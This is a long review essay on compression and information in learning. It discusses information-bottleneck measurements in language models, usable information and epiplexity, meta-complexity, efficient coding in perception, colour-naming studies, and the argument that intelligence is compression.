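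They call the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) the model's optimality. The data processing inequality implies that it can't exceed 1, and they treat 1 as the bottleneck limit. The true limit may be lower, but they could calculate it only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and assumed a straight line for larger ones.

Most of the evidence on training comes from OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both preceding and following tokens rose at first. As the loss flattened, information about the preceding token began to fall while information about the next one held steady, so the ratio moved towards 1. The same pattern appeared on two other collections of text and with 50 random directions instead of 100. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completed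 the first phase, but then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the limit.

Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress. The small models that support this have 1.7 billion parameters or fewer, and the Pythia models, another open family, show the opposite pattern. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters expanded and then compressed its representations, while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, against 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model, so Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model was undertrained. If so, compression depends on a model's size relative to its training data, and 7 billion parameters is not a general threshold.

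The measurement has other limits. Most long passages occur only once, so the researchers described the context by its last one to four tokens, although the models read up to 512. The ratio came closer to 1 with longer sequences, which they take to mean that models compress information about context especially well. Scarce data may explain part of this trend. If every four-token sequence occurred only once in the sample, each group would contain a single vector, so the two estimates would be identical and the ratio would be exactly 1 even for an untrained model. They acknowledge that the four-token figures are noisy and rely on shorter sequences for their main comparisons. The estimate also ignores the vectors' length and, like the older binned figures, depends on the chosen resolution. The researchers claim only that it is useful for comparing models on the same data.

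They also compared 47 open models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The correlations are between ranks:

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the preceding token, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token, I(Z;Y) | 0.08 (not significant) |
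| Ratio of the two | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

The last measure, preference information, estimates how much information the vectors contain about which of two answers to a prompt human raters preferred. It gave the strongest result. On the benchmark for following instructions, preference information had a correlation of 0.39 and the ratio only 0.07. This is not evidence for compression, because a model scores high on the measure by keeping a certain kind of information. Raters also tend to prefer correct answers, so the measure may partly reflect whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, which most of the benchmarks test as well. Models from one family share data and training methods, so the 47 models are not independent cases.

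The correlation of 0.52 supports the bottleneck idea, and the researchers obtained it from general web text, without using the benchmark questions. It does not show whether better compression makes a model more capable or good training produces both.

### Irrelevant details in the output

An optimal bottleneck for a yes-or-no question would pass on only the information relevant to the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that accept images. They showed each model a scene with several objects and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as whether the scene contained a blue cylinder. Then they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover other facts about the scene from the model's internal vectors and from its logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token.

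The internal vectors revealed nearly everything about the scene. The scores for "yes" and "no" alone revealed little more than the answer and whether the researchers had blurred the image, but the 30 to 40 highest scores revealed a good deal about the object the question was about. With Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, probes identified the object's colour 84% of the time (12% by guessing) and its size 73% of the time (50% by guessing). Probes could also recover properties that the question had not mentioned, though less accurately. With several hundred scores, they could estimate the number of other objects. Some commercial services show users the top 20 scores, and probes still did better than chance on many properties in a simulation of this, so the leak is also a privacy problem.

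A model might keep such details because a user could ask about the object's size next, and a general-purpose model can't know in advance which question is coming. Fedzechkina and colleagues raise this point themselves and conclude that it is unclear what the target Y is for such a model. The point applies better to the internal vectors than to the logits, which are used only to select the next token.

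These results are compatible with those of Conklin and colleagues. Their measure captures the broad direction of vectors averaged over thousands of texts, so a detail that a trained probe can find may hardly change the entropy over 100 directions. A model can move towards the estimated limit while still carrying a lot of information that its answer doesn't need.

### Shorter reasoning

The bottleneck has a clearer use where a program can check the answer. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and long chains are expensive. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, treat the chain as the representation Z, the prompt as X and the correct answer as Y. The standard method doesn't fit this case, because it assumes that everything the answer needs from the prompt passes through Z. A language model can look back at the prompt while it writes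 the answer, so a chain that repeats the prompt wastes bits. They therefore use a conditional bottleneck, which maximises

I(Z;Y|X) − β I(X;Z)

The first term measures only the information about the answer that the chain adds to what the prompt already provides. Neither term is easy to compute, so in training they replace the first with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and the second with the code length of the chain under a separate language model that stays fixed. If that model gave every token the same probability, the penalty would depend only on the number of tokens, so the usual length penalty is a special case.

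The mild version of this penalty raised the average accuracy of DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 44.8% to 46.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. It also cut the average chain from 6,747 tokens to 5,101. Using a larger fixed model halved the average length and left accuracy almost unchanged at 44.7%. Many of the gains on single benchmarks are within the margin of error, but accuracy rose in 25 of 32 comparisons across models and subjects. The method was 1.6 to 3.9 percentage points more accurate than a flat length penalty that produced chains of about the same average length.

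Phrases that signal redundant reasoning were 47% rarer in one model and 61% rarer in another under a penalty based on code length than under the flat penalty. Their share of the remaining text also fell. This may be surprising, because a penalty based on code length is small for stock phrases, which a language model predicts easily. Massoli and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and shorter chains of reasoning sometimes lowered scores in other subjects. Another small model, DLER-1.5B, lost between 1.5 and 4.2 points on graduate-level science questions.

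## Information that a learner with limited computation can use

An encrypted novel is useless to a reader without the key, but by Shannon's measure it can carry as much information as the plain text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. With unlimited computing time, anyone could encrypt every possible text until one matched the encrypted novel. The encrypted and plain versions therefore have the same mutual information with any label, such as the novel's genre, although the genre is much easier to guess from the plain text.

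Reversibly scrambling a representation doesn't change its mutual information with other variables, so a representation that suits a learner can have the same mutual information as one the learner can't use. This matters most for methods that train networks to keep as much information as possible.

### Learning by maximising mutual information

The information bottleneck needs a target to predict, and most images have no labels. In 1988 Ralph Linsker proposed the InfoMax principle of choosing the representation that shares the most mutual information with the input, subject to constraints on its form. The bottleneck instead penalises this quantity. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) describes how bottleneck methods minimise an upper bound on mutual information, while many newer methods maximise a lower bound.

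Without constraints, a copy of the input would be an ideal InfoMax representation. Modern methods avoid this by comparing two views of the same thing, such as the top and bottom halves of a picture. An encoder turns each view into a vector, and training maximises the mutual information between the two vectors. In contrastive predictive coding, the network processes the patches of a picture in a fixed order, summarises the first few, and maximises the mutual information between that summary and a later patch.

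Mutual information between such vectors is very hard to calculate, so researchers estimate it with a matching task. Given the top and bottom halves of 128 pictures, a function called the critic scores every combination, and the scores give a probability p for each top half's true partner. The estimate, InfoNCE, is the average of log2(128p). It is 0 bits if the critic gives every candidate the same probability and 7 bits if it gives every correct match a probability of 1. If the pictures are drawn independently, the estimate is on average no larger than the true mutual information.

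In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019), Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues tested whether mutual information explains why these methods work. They trained encoders on the two halves of handwritten digits, then trained a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, to name the digit from the representation of its top half. A linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of the top half is right about 85% of the time, and a small network trained on the labels reaches about 94%.

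In one experiment the encoders were reversible at every setting of their weights, so the true mutual information was at its maximum throughout training. Yet the estimate of it rose during training, and a linear classifier became more accurate on the encoders' output than on raw pixels. The researchers then trained a reversible encoder of the same design to make the digits as hard as possible for a linear classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell well below its accuracy on raw pixels, although this encoder also had the maximum mutual information. The researchers point out that a PNG file is compressed and preserves every bit of a picture, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on the file than on the pixels.

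More accurate estimates did not produce better representations either. With a second estimator, the most flexible critic gave the highest, and therefore closest, lower bound, but its representations barely beat raw pixels. The simplest critic gave the lowest bound and the best representations. When two encoder designs reached the same estimate, a convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns everywhere in a picture, clearly beat a plain network, although both reach about 94% accuracy when trained on labels.

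Tschannen and colleagues suggest that the methods work mainly because training moves the vectors of matching views close together and those of other views apart. This would favour a simple critic, which amounts to a measure of closeness. Users of these methods often draw the wrong answers in the matching game from the same picture or speaker, which breaks the assumption of independence, so the estimate can exceed the true mutual information. The experiments used only small pictures of digits, but one reversible encoder with poor accuracy is enough to show that maximising mutual information does not guarantee a good representation.

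### Counting only what a predictor can extract

Xu and colleagues propose measuring information relative to a set V of predictors that the learner is able to use, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain design. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average code length for Y that any predictor in V achieves without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest with X. The predictive V-information is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

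If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it is the amount of variance that a linear regression explains.

Suppose X is two tosses of a fair coin and Y is "yes" if they differ. The tosses determine Y, so the mutual information is one bit. But each toss alone is unrelated to Y, and a linear classifier that adds up evidence from the two can do no better than guess, so its usable information is zero. If an earlier step works out whether the tosses differ and gives the linear classifier the result, the classifier gets the full bit.

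Processing has raised the usable information from zero to one bit, whereas the data processing inequality rules out any such increase in mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing step creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use. Decrypting the novel has the same effect, as does passing data through the layers of a neural network. This gives an information-theoretic reason to learn representations. It also explains why the reversible encoders differed in how much information a linear classifier could extract.

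Usable information depends on direction. The input of a one-way function carries much more usable information about the output than the output does about the input. Xu and colleagues also tested 20-frame videos of two moving digits. Each frame determines the others, so every pair of frames shares the same amount of Shannon information. For a network that predicts images, usable information tended to fall as frames were further apart, and an algorithm could recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

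Someone still has to choose V. Some designers of fair decision systems train representations that hide race or gender from a particular type of network. On three data sets, Xu and colleagues found that such representations usually revealed more about these attributes to other types of network. Finzi and colleagues object that V limits how a predictor works but not how hard it is to find, so the best predictor in V may take unlimited data or computation to train. The measure also needs a target Y, and a developer choosing training data for a general-purpose model can't list every task in advance.

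### Three conflicts with practice

Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", as a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. They motivate it with three results of information theory that seem to conflict with practice.

Deterministic processing cannot create information. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training procedure is also short, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. The Kolmogorov complexity of those parameters is small, because a short program could reproduce them by repeating the training run.

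Finzi and colleagues argue that computation produced AlphaZero's knowledge. A short program can play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. A player with less time needs to know the value of pieces, good openings and common tactics, and a program that contains this knowledge is much longer. They infer their conclusion from simpler systems and do not measure how many bits of structure AlphaZero's network contains.

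Information theory also implies that describing X and then Y takes the same number of bits as describing Y and then X. But language models predict English better forwards than backwards, and two primes followed by their product are easier to predict than the product followed by the primes.

The best possible predictor of data is its source, but a model may still need to learn more than how the data arose. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A murder mystery writer can choose the culprit first and write the clues to fit, while a model that predicts the name has to work it out from the clues.

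One test of the idea used a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, that a simple rule updates four times. The model saw the starting row except for its first h cells, with h between 0 and 5, and had to predict the final row. Its loss settled at h bits per row, the theoretical minimum, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with h, as if it were trying all 2^h possible beginnings. The estimated structure also grew with h, although the program that generated the data only applied the rule and deleted some cells.

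### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

The definition is a two-part description length with a time limit. Let X be a random data set and T a limit on running time. Among all programs P that give probabilities to data sets within the limit, P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over X. The epiplexity is |P*|, and the time-bounded entropy is the average code length of the data under P*. In the example of 1,000 tosses with 800 heads, the few bits that state the coin's bias are part of the structure and the remaining 722.7 bits are entropy. Fair coin tosses have high entropy but almost no structure, because a tiny program that gives all strings the same probability is the best model. A repeating pattern has little of either.

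A pseudorandom generator can stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 256 bits plus the length of the generator. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a learner limited to polynomial time, the output's entropy is nearly its full length and its epiplexity is little more than a constant.

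The proof uses a model's code lengths as a test of randomness. By Kraft's inequality, a model can save 20 bits on at most about one in a million truly random strings, so an efficient model that regularly saved 20 bits on the generator's output would distinguish that output from random strings. By definition no efficient test can do this, so every efficient model needs nearly n bits. The tiny program that treats all strings alike already gives a total of n bits plus its own length, and a longer program would lower the total only if it saved more bits on the data than it added in length.

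The generator can't serve as the model, because the definition requires a program that can both produce samples and calculate the probability of any string. Calculating that probability means finding out whether some seed leads to the string. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow makes a related distinction between sources that a computer can sample and the narrower class of distributions whose probabilities it can compute. Machine learning models are often trained on data from the wider class but produce distributions in the narrower one, and Fortnow argues that this helps them manage complexity through probability.

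Epiplexity thus depends on the observer. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that simulated crises can teach a risk model a lot about how crises unfold. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same simulated crises can collapse, because the model has little left to learn from them.

If one-way functions exist, there are data sets whose epiplexity grows without limit as the data get longer. The proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, however, and does not identify an example. The evidence that real data contain far more epiplexity than this comes from measurements.

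### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search neural networks of different sizes and training lengths, within a fixed budget of computation. The simplest estimate of a network's description length is the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the loss is 8 bits per token over the first million tokens, 5 over the second million and 4 from then on, the estimate is 4 million + 1 million = 5 million bits. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once.

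This area is the regret of a prequential code. Yang and colleagues found that networks with more regret had larger generalisation gaps, whereas Finzi and colleagues treat a large area as a good sign. Yang and colleagues compared networks on the same data, while Finzi and colleagues compare data for the same budget. The estimate also works only if the network is trained on each example only once, because memorising random labels gives high regret too.

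The method also has a theoretical weakness, because subtracting one code length from another relies on the rule that order is irrelevant, which can fail under a time limit. Finzi and colleagues therefore also use a stricter method, which trains a copy of the network on text sampled from the original. The sender needs bits only for the difference between the two networks' predictions, because any typical sample will do. The stricter method usually gives a figure several times smaller and takes 2 to 10 times as long, but it ranks data sets in much the same way.

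Scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data, extend the estimate to data sets too large to test. Finzi and colleagues derive the limit for unlimited computation, using the loss-curve method. With the constants they list, a trillion tokens of each kind of data come to:

| Data | Structure (billion bits) | Time-bounded entropy (billion bits) | Structure as share of total |
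|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,664 | 3.3% |
| Pictures, 32 × 32 pixels | 5 | 3,326 | 0.2% |
| Pictures as 32 × 32 learned codes | 14 | 4,801 | 0.3% |
| Video as learned codes | 7 | 1,662 | 0.4% |

Text has far more structure per token, which may help explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks. But a token of text is not equivalent to a pixel, and the figures come from extrapolating the scaling laws to unlimited computation. The formula also assigns more structure to data on which models improve slowly, because a slow decline in loss leaves a larger area under the curve.

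### Changing the order and running a rule

To test the effect of order, Finzi and colleagues trained models with 1 million to 160 million parameters on 5 billion characters of chess games. One version listed the moves and then the final position, which the moves determine. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the game had reached it. Shannon's theory assigns both versions the same information. With little computation, the models extracted similar amounts of structure from both. With more computation, the version that began with the final position had higher entropy and epiplexity.

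They then trained a 10-million-parameter model from each version on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The model that had seen positions first was clearly better at judging on a nine-step scale which side was ahead. The two models were equally accurate on hard chess puzzles.

The other experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. The first row determines the last, so the conditional Shannon entropy is zero for every rule. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted the result, and there was little entropy or structure. Under rule 30, the loss did not fall, and nearly all the information looked random. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, and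 the loss fell slowly throughout training, indicating a lot of structure.

More computation can also lower the estimated structure, or epiplexity. With 64 updates of rule 54, epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget. Above a certain budget, it dropped abruptly, because a network that wrote out the row after every fourth update then gave a shorter total description. Finzi and colleagues think smaller budgets forced the models to learn how the moving patterns behave, while a larger one let them apply the rule directly. They expect such drops to be rare in natural data, because simulating the processes behind those data would take far too much computation.

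### Recognising data that can be compressed

A learner may also fail to detect that its data have a short description. Goldberg and colleagues survey meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine an object's complexity. A typical problem is to decide whether some program of at most s bits prints a given string within t steps. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this is computable, because a computer can run every such program for t steps. But running them all is infeasible when s = 1,000, because there are about 2^1000 of them.

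An efficient method for recognising compressible strings would break every pseudorandom generator, because a generator's output has a short description and most random strings do not. So if one-way functions exist, no such method does. Data may then be highly compressible without any efficient learner being able to detect it, so "learning is compression" can't mean that everything with a short description is learnable.

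In the other direction, a method of recognising structure can be turned into a learner, even though a recogniser only answers yes or no and a learner has to produce a rule. Suppose a test accepts 90% of the 100-bit strings from some source and 10% of truly random ones. If we replace the last bit with a coin toss, then the last two, and so on until the whole string is random, the acceptance rate falls by 80 percentage points over 100 steps, so at some step it falls by at least 0.8 points. A predictor can use the drop at that step to guess the bit in that position from the earlier ones with at least 50.8% accuracy. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a source passes all efficient tests if and only if it is unpredictable.

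Turning this slight edge into an accurate learner takes further techniques from the theory of pseudorandom generators, which Goldberg and colleagues describe. Some of the results they survey show that efficient learning is fully equivalent to solving a compression problem. Most concern very general kinds of learning, which are intractable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Narrower tasks may be easier, and the survey's techniques may apply to some of them.

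### Structure and usefulness

Finzi and colleagues hope that epiplexity can guide the choice of training data. They reanalysed an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 125 billion tokens, in which an algorithm favoured the sources of text on which the loss was falling fastest. This model did better on seven tasks than one trained on an ordinary mixture, and its data had a higher estimated epiplexity. This is weak evidence that epiplexity caused the improvement, because choosing data with a fast-falling loss tends to increase the area under the loss curve, and therefore the estimate, anyway.

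They also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure in the data, and a great deal of that structure may be irrelevant to the task. The chess model that learned more from seeing positions first was no better at puzzles.

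## Compression in human perception and thought

Brains also learn with limited resources. A human eye has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells, but only about a million nerve fibres lead from it to the brain, so the eye can't pass on everything it detects. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed what is now called the efficient coding hypothesis, that sensory neurons recode their signals to remove redundancy while losing little information.

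### Efficient codes in the senses

Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so cells that each signalled the brightness of a single point would mostly repeat one another. Many cells in the retina respond instead to the difference in brightness between a small patch and its surroundings, so they send little when the eye is facing a blank wall.

The hypothesis also makes numerical predictions. A neuron with four distinguishable levels of response carries at most 2 bits per reading, and only if it uses all four levels equally often. If the contrasts covered by one level occur 70% of the time, and those covered by each of the others occur 10% of the time, the neuron carries only 1.36 bits. It would carry more if it spread the common contrasts over more levels. In 1981 Simon Laughlin measured the contrasts in a fly's natural surroundings and worked out the response curve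 that would use every level equally often. The curve of a neuron in the fly's visual system matched it closely. This is strong evidence for the hypothesis, because Laughlin derived the predicted curve from the surroundings and did not fit it to the neuron.

Cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether a compact code for natural images would have the same property. They described each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, I, as a weighted sum of 192 patterns φ_i, and looked for the patterns and weights a_i that minimise

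Σ (I − Σ a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ S(a_i)

The first term adds up the squared errors over the pixels. The second penalises nonzero weights, so that only a few patterns are active for any one patch. This is called a sparse code. λ sets the balance between the two terms, which can be read as code lengths, one for the errors and one for the weights. The patterns started out random. After training on photographs of natural scenery, most looked like small edges and bars, each with its own position, angle and width, much like the preferred stimuli of the cells.

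The resemblance is good evidence that a sparse code could produce such cells. It is weaker evidence that the cortex is optimised for sparseness, because optimising for other goals leads to similar filters. Neural networks trained only to name the objects in photographs also learn edge detectors in their first layer. A sparse code saves energy by reducing neural activity, but it doesn't reduce the number of neurons. The primary visual cortex has over a hundred times as many neurons as the optic nerve has fibres.

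### Colour words across languages

People can distinguish far more colours than any language has names for, so colour words are a lossy code. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this code is efficient by the standard of the information bottleneck. It used surveys in which speakers of English and of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips.

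In their model, a speaker who sees a chip has a slightly uncertain idea of its colour, represented as a normal distribution over a space where distance roughly matches perceived difference. The speaker chooses a word, and the listener infers a distribution from it. A vocabulary's complexity is the mutual information between the speaker's meanings and the words, and its accuracy is the mutual information between the words and the colours. The bottleneck limit is the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity.

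All the languages lay close to the limit. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured each language's distance from it by subtracting the best possible bottleneck score from the language's score and dividing by β, using the β that suits that language best. The distance averaged 0.18 across 95 of the 110 languages. They left out the other 15 because some chips had too few responses. The best β averaged 1.03, so accuracy counted for only slightly more than simplicity.

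A small loss is not impressive in itself, because a language with a single word for all colours would have a loss of zero. The researchers therefore compared each language with 39 artificial versions, made by shifting its whole naming pattern along the range of hues. These versions have as many words as the original but different boundaries between colours. Of the real languages, 93% did better than all their artificial versions, and the rest did better than most of them. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* rebuilt the model and got the same result, with languages clustered at the simpler end of the limit.

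The model also requires an estimate of how often people talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data and tested the model on languages they had held out. When they instead assumed that every colour chip was equally common, the average loss rose only to 0.24, but the mismatch between the real colour categories and the optimal ones rose from 0.18 to 0.39, where 0 is a perfect match. So the finding that languages are close to the limit is fairly robust, but how well the model predicts a language's categories depends more on the assumed frequencies. The model also predicts that yellow emerges first, whereas the simplest vocabularies in the survey have words for black, white and red and no dominant yellow.

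*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists similar results for names of containers and animals, personal pronouns, and grammatical markers of number and tense. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) review this kind of work and caution that the models are idealisations, so researchers have to check whether an explanation still holds under weaker assumptions.

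Efficient colour words do not seem to require a human brain. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, had pairs of networks play a game in which one told the other which colour it saw. The networks' vocabularies were about as efficient as human ones, and this efficiency depended on the networks having to use discrete symbols. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found that networks reached human-like systems most clearly when they learned from an earlier generation and also communicated with each other.

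Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, got a similar result from learning alone. They showed a language model a few of 330 colours labelled with made-up words, asked it to label all of them, and used a sample of its answers as the examples for the next round. The labels were random at first, and the prompt called the colours only "features". All four large models they tested moved close to the limit, typically within about four rounds. Google's Gemini 2.0 covered the range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three settled on simpler systems. In an earlier experiment, chains of human learners also drifted towards the limit. The models' tendency may come from the large amount of human text they were trained on, but Imel and Zaslavsky leave its origin open.

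### Do people compress less than language models?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that people and language models balance compression against meaning differently. They took 1,049 everyday items from 1970s psychology experiments in which people had sorted items into 34 categories and rated how typical each one was of its category. They then used k-means, an algorithm that looks for the clusters with the least spread, to group the vectors that more than 40 models assign to the same items.

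The models' categories roughly matched human ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and did as well as or better than models a hundred times its size. Within categories, the match was poor. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but for most models, the similarity between the vectors for an item and its category had a correlation below 0.2 with human typicality ratings. Word2Vec, a much older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.35 to 0.44.

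The claim that models compress harder comes from a separate score,

I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its cluster)

where X is the item, C its cluster and β is set to 1. A lower score is supposed to mean a better balance between compression and meaning. The human categories scored worse than the models' clusters at every number of clusters tested, and Shani and colleagues conclude that people accept statistical inefficiency in return for richer concepts.

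This conclusion does not follow, because the score measures distances between the model's own vectors, and k-means picks its clusters to make those distances small. Suppose four items lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. K-means groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, which takes one bit and scores 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A person might group 0 with 10 and 1 with 11 because of some property that the line doesn't capture. That grouping also takes one bit, but it scores 1 + 25 = 26. The scoring method therefore almost guarantees that human categories score worse. Their higher score also means that they preserve less of the similarity recorded in the vectors, which is not evidence of richer meaning. The score also adds bits to squared distances, so doubling the length of every vector would quadruple the second term and leave the first unchanged.

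The typicality result is better evidence that models lose distinctions that people keep. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) also suggests this. It compared networks of word associations, definitions and category relations, and found that people's three networks could not be merged without loss, while those of Mistral and Llama 3 partly could.

But the vectors may still contain a distinction that is missing from the clusters. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) examined seven models on 36,308 Reddit comments that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. In every model, the vectors split most clearly into two clusters, roughly positive and negative, but linear classifiers trained on the same vectors recovered much of the finer detail. The human labels also form broad positive and negative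 groups, so some of the coarseness may come from the emotions themselves rather than the models.

Shani and colleagues found no significant link between their score and results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but they had only 13 models. Conklin and colleagues used a different measure of compression and found a link with benchmark scores. They note that researchers disagree about how to assess compression.

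### Easy and hard categories

If people look for short descriptions, they should find a category harder to learn when its shortest description is longer. In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman tested this on 76 kinds of category defined by logical rules. For example, a category might contain four of eight objects that are each large or small, black or white, and a triangle or a square.

| Category | Shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not" | Features mentioned |
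|---|---|---|
| Black objects | black | 1 |
| Black triangles and white squares | (black and triangle) or (white and square) | 4 |
| Objects with an odd number of the features large, black and triangular | (large and ((black and triangle) or (white and square))) or (small and ((black and square) or (white and triangle))) | 10 |

People learn the first category almost at once and find the third very hard. Across Feldman's categories, difficulty rose with the length of the formula. People also learned a category more easily when it had fewer members than non-members, even though a category and its complement have formulas of the same length.

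The lengths also depend on the logical vocabulary. If "exactly one of" were a basic connective like "and", the second category would need two mentions (exactly one of black and square) and the third, which is the hardest, only three. The third category's formula would then be shorter than the one for "large black objects and small triangles", which takes four mentions either way and which people find easier. Ronald Vigo pointed out in 2006 that, even with Feldman's connectives, some of the published formulas were not the shortest, and that the correct lengths no longer give the known order of difficulty. For example, "large black objects and small triangles" has the same length as the second category in the table, but people find it harder to learn. Steven Piantadosi and colleagues later used people's learning data to infer which connectives people rely on. That is a reasonable way to study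 the language of thought, but a good fit is less impressive when the language is itself inferred from the data.

### Simplicity as a general principle

Nick Chater, a psychologist, and Paul Vitányi proposed in 2003 that simplicity could unify cognitive science. In perception, language learning and categorisation, finite data fit infinitely many patterns. Chater and Vitányi suggested that the mind prefers the pattern that gives the shortest description of the data. On this view, two things are similar if a short program turns one into the other.

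When a square card covers the corner of another card, the lower card could be a square or an L-shape whose notch exactly fits the upper card, but people see a square. If the notch could have had any of 10,000 combinations of size and position, describing it takes an extra 13.3 bits, so the square has the shorter description. A theory that people see the most probable arrangement also predicts a square, because the notch would fit by chance only once in 10,000 times. Psychologists had long argued over whether perception favours the simplest or the most probable interpretation, but the two principles can be made to agree if an interpretation with probability p has a code length of log2(1/p).

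This agreement is also the proposal's weakness. Every predictor favours simplicity in some sense, as Sterkenburg remarked, so any evidence that people choose what is probable can be reinterpreted as evidence that they choose what is simple. The proposal is testable only if researchers specify the code in advance, as Laughlin did for the fly.

*Intelligence Via Compression of Information* (Wolff, 2023) makes the strongest claim, that human learning, perception and thinking all compress information by finding matching patterns and merging them. For example, people shorten a treaty's long name to its initials, the brain merges the views from two eyes, and 5 + 7 is short for adding 1 to 5 seven times. Wolff also cites Barlow, who in 1969 noticed a "rather fascinating similarity" between compression and answering an intelligence test. These examples show that compression is common in thought.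 But almost anything that reuses an earlier result can be described as merging matches, and the article names no observation that would count against the theory.

### A constraint or a purpose?

Even a perfectly efficient code would not show that compression is the brain's purpose, because compression could be a means of saving energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so an animal benefits from economical signals whatever it uses its brain for. The colour experiments support this reading, since efficient vocabularies also appeared in networks trained to win a game and in language models trained to predict text. Karl Friston's free energy principle conflicts with this distinction between means and purpose, because it implies that action also serves to keep surprisal low.

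Like any lossy compression, these codes also depend on a choice of which errors matter. Olshausen and Field measured squared error in pixels, and the colour model used distances in a space based on human colour vision. An animal's needs can shape the code through this choice.

People also retain a lot of detail that a compact code would drop. In a 2008 experiment, Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 pictures of objects over five and a half hours. When asked which of two pictures they had seen, people were right 87% of the time even if both showed the same object in different states or positions. Someone who had stored only "a cupboard" could not know whether they had seen it open or closed. Stored details may improve later predictions, as memorised rare cases can for a classifier, but anyone who defends the compression view this way gives up the idea that a good mind discards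 as much as it can.

In 2001 Barlow wrote that his original hypothesis had put too much emphasis on compression and on saving neurons, but had been right about the importance of redundancy. Repeated patterns in sensory input are evidence of how the world is organised, and a brain can learn from them without removing them from its signals.

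## Whether intelligence is compression

Even if compression is only a means to an end for the brain, a machine that compressed its data well enough might still be intelligent. In 2006 Marcus Hutter began offering prize money for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, hoping to encourage progress towards artificial intelligence. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who runs a similar benchmark, wrote a rationale for both that includes a section headed "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence". Jack Rae and Ilya Sutskever, both then at OpenAI, defended related views of language models in 2023.

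### The argument

Their arguments differ in detail but share three premises:

1. A system that predicts data better can compress them better, and vice versa.
2. Acting intelligently requires predicting what will happen.
3. Predicting human text well enough requires all the abilities that people call intelligence.

Arithmetic coding establishes premise 1, apart from exceptions involving one-way functions. In the Hutter Prize FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter notes that someone who recognises a string as digits of π can both compress it and name the next digit.

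Premise 2 is plausible for anything that takes planning, because a planner has to compare the likely results of different actions. But it isn't true of every successful action. Someone can play noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up a good move for each position in a table, without predicting anything, although whoever filled in the table had to look ahead.

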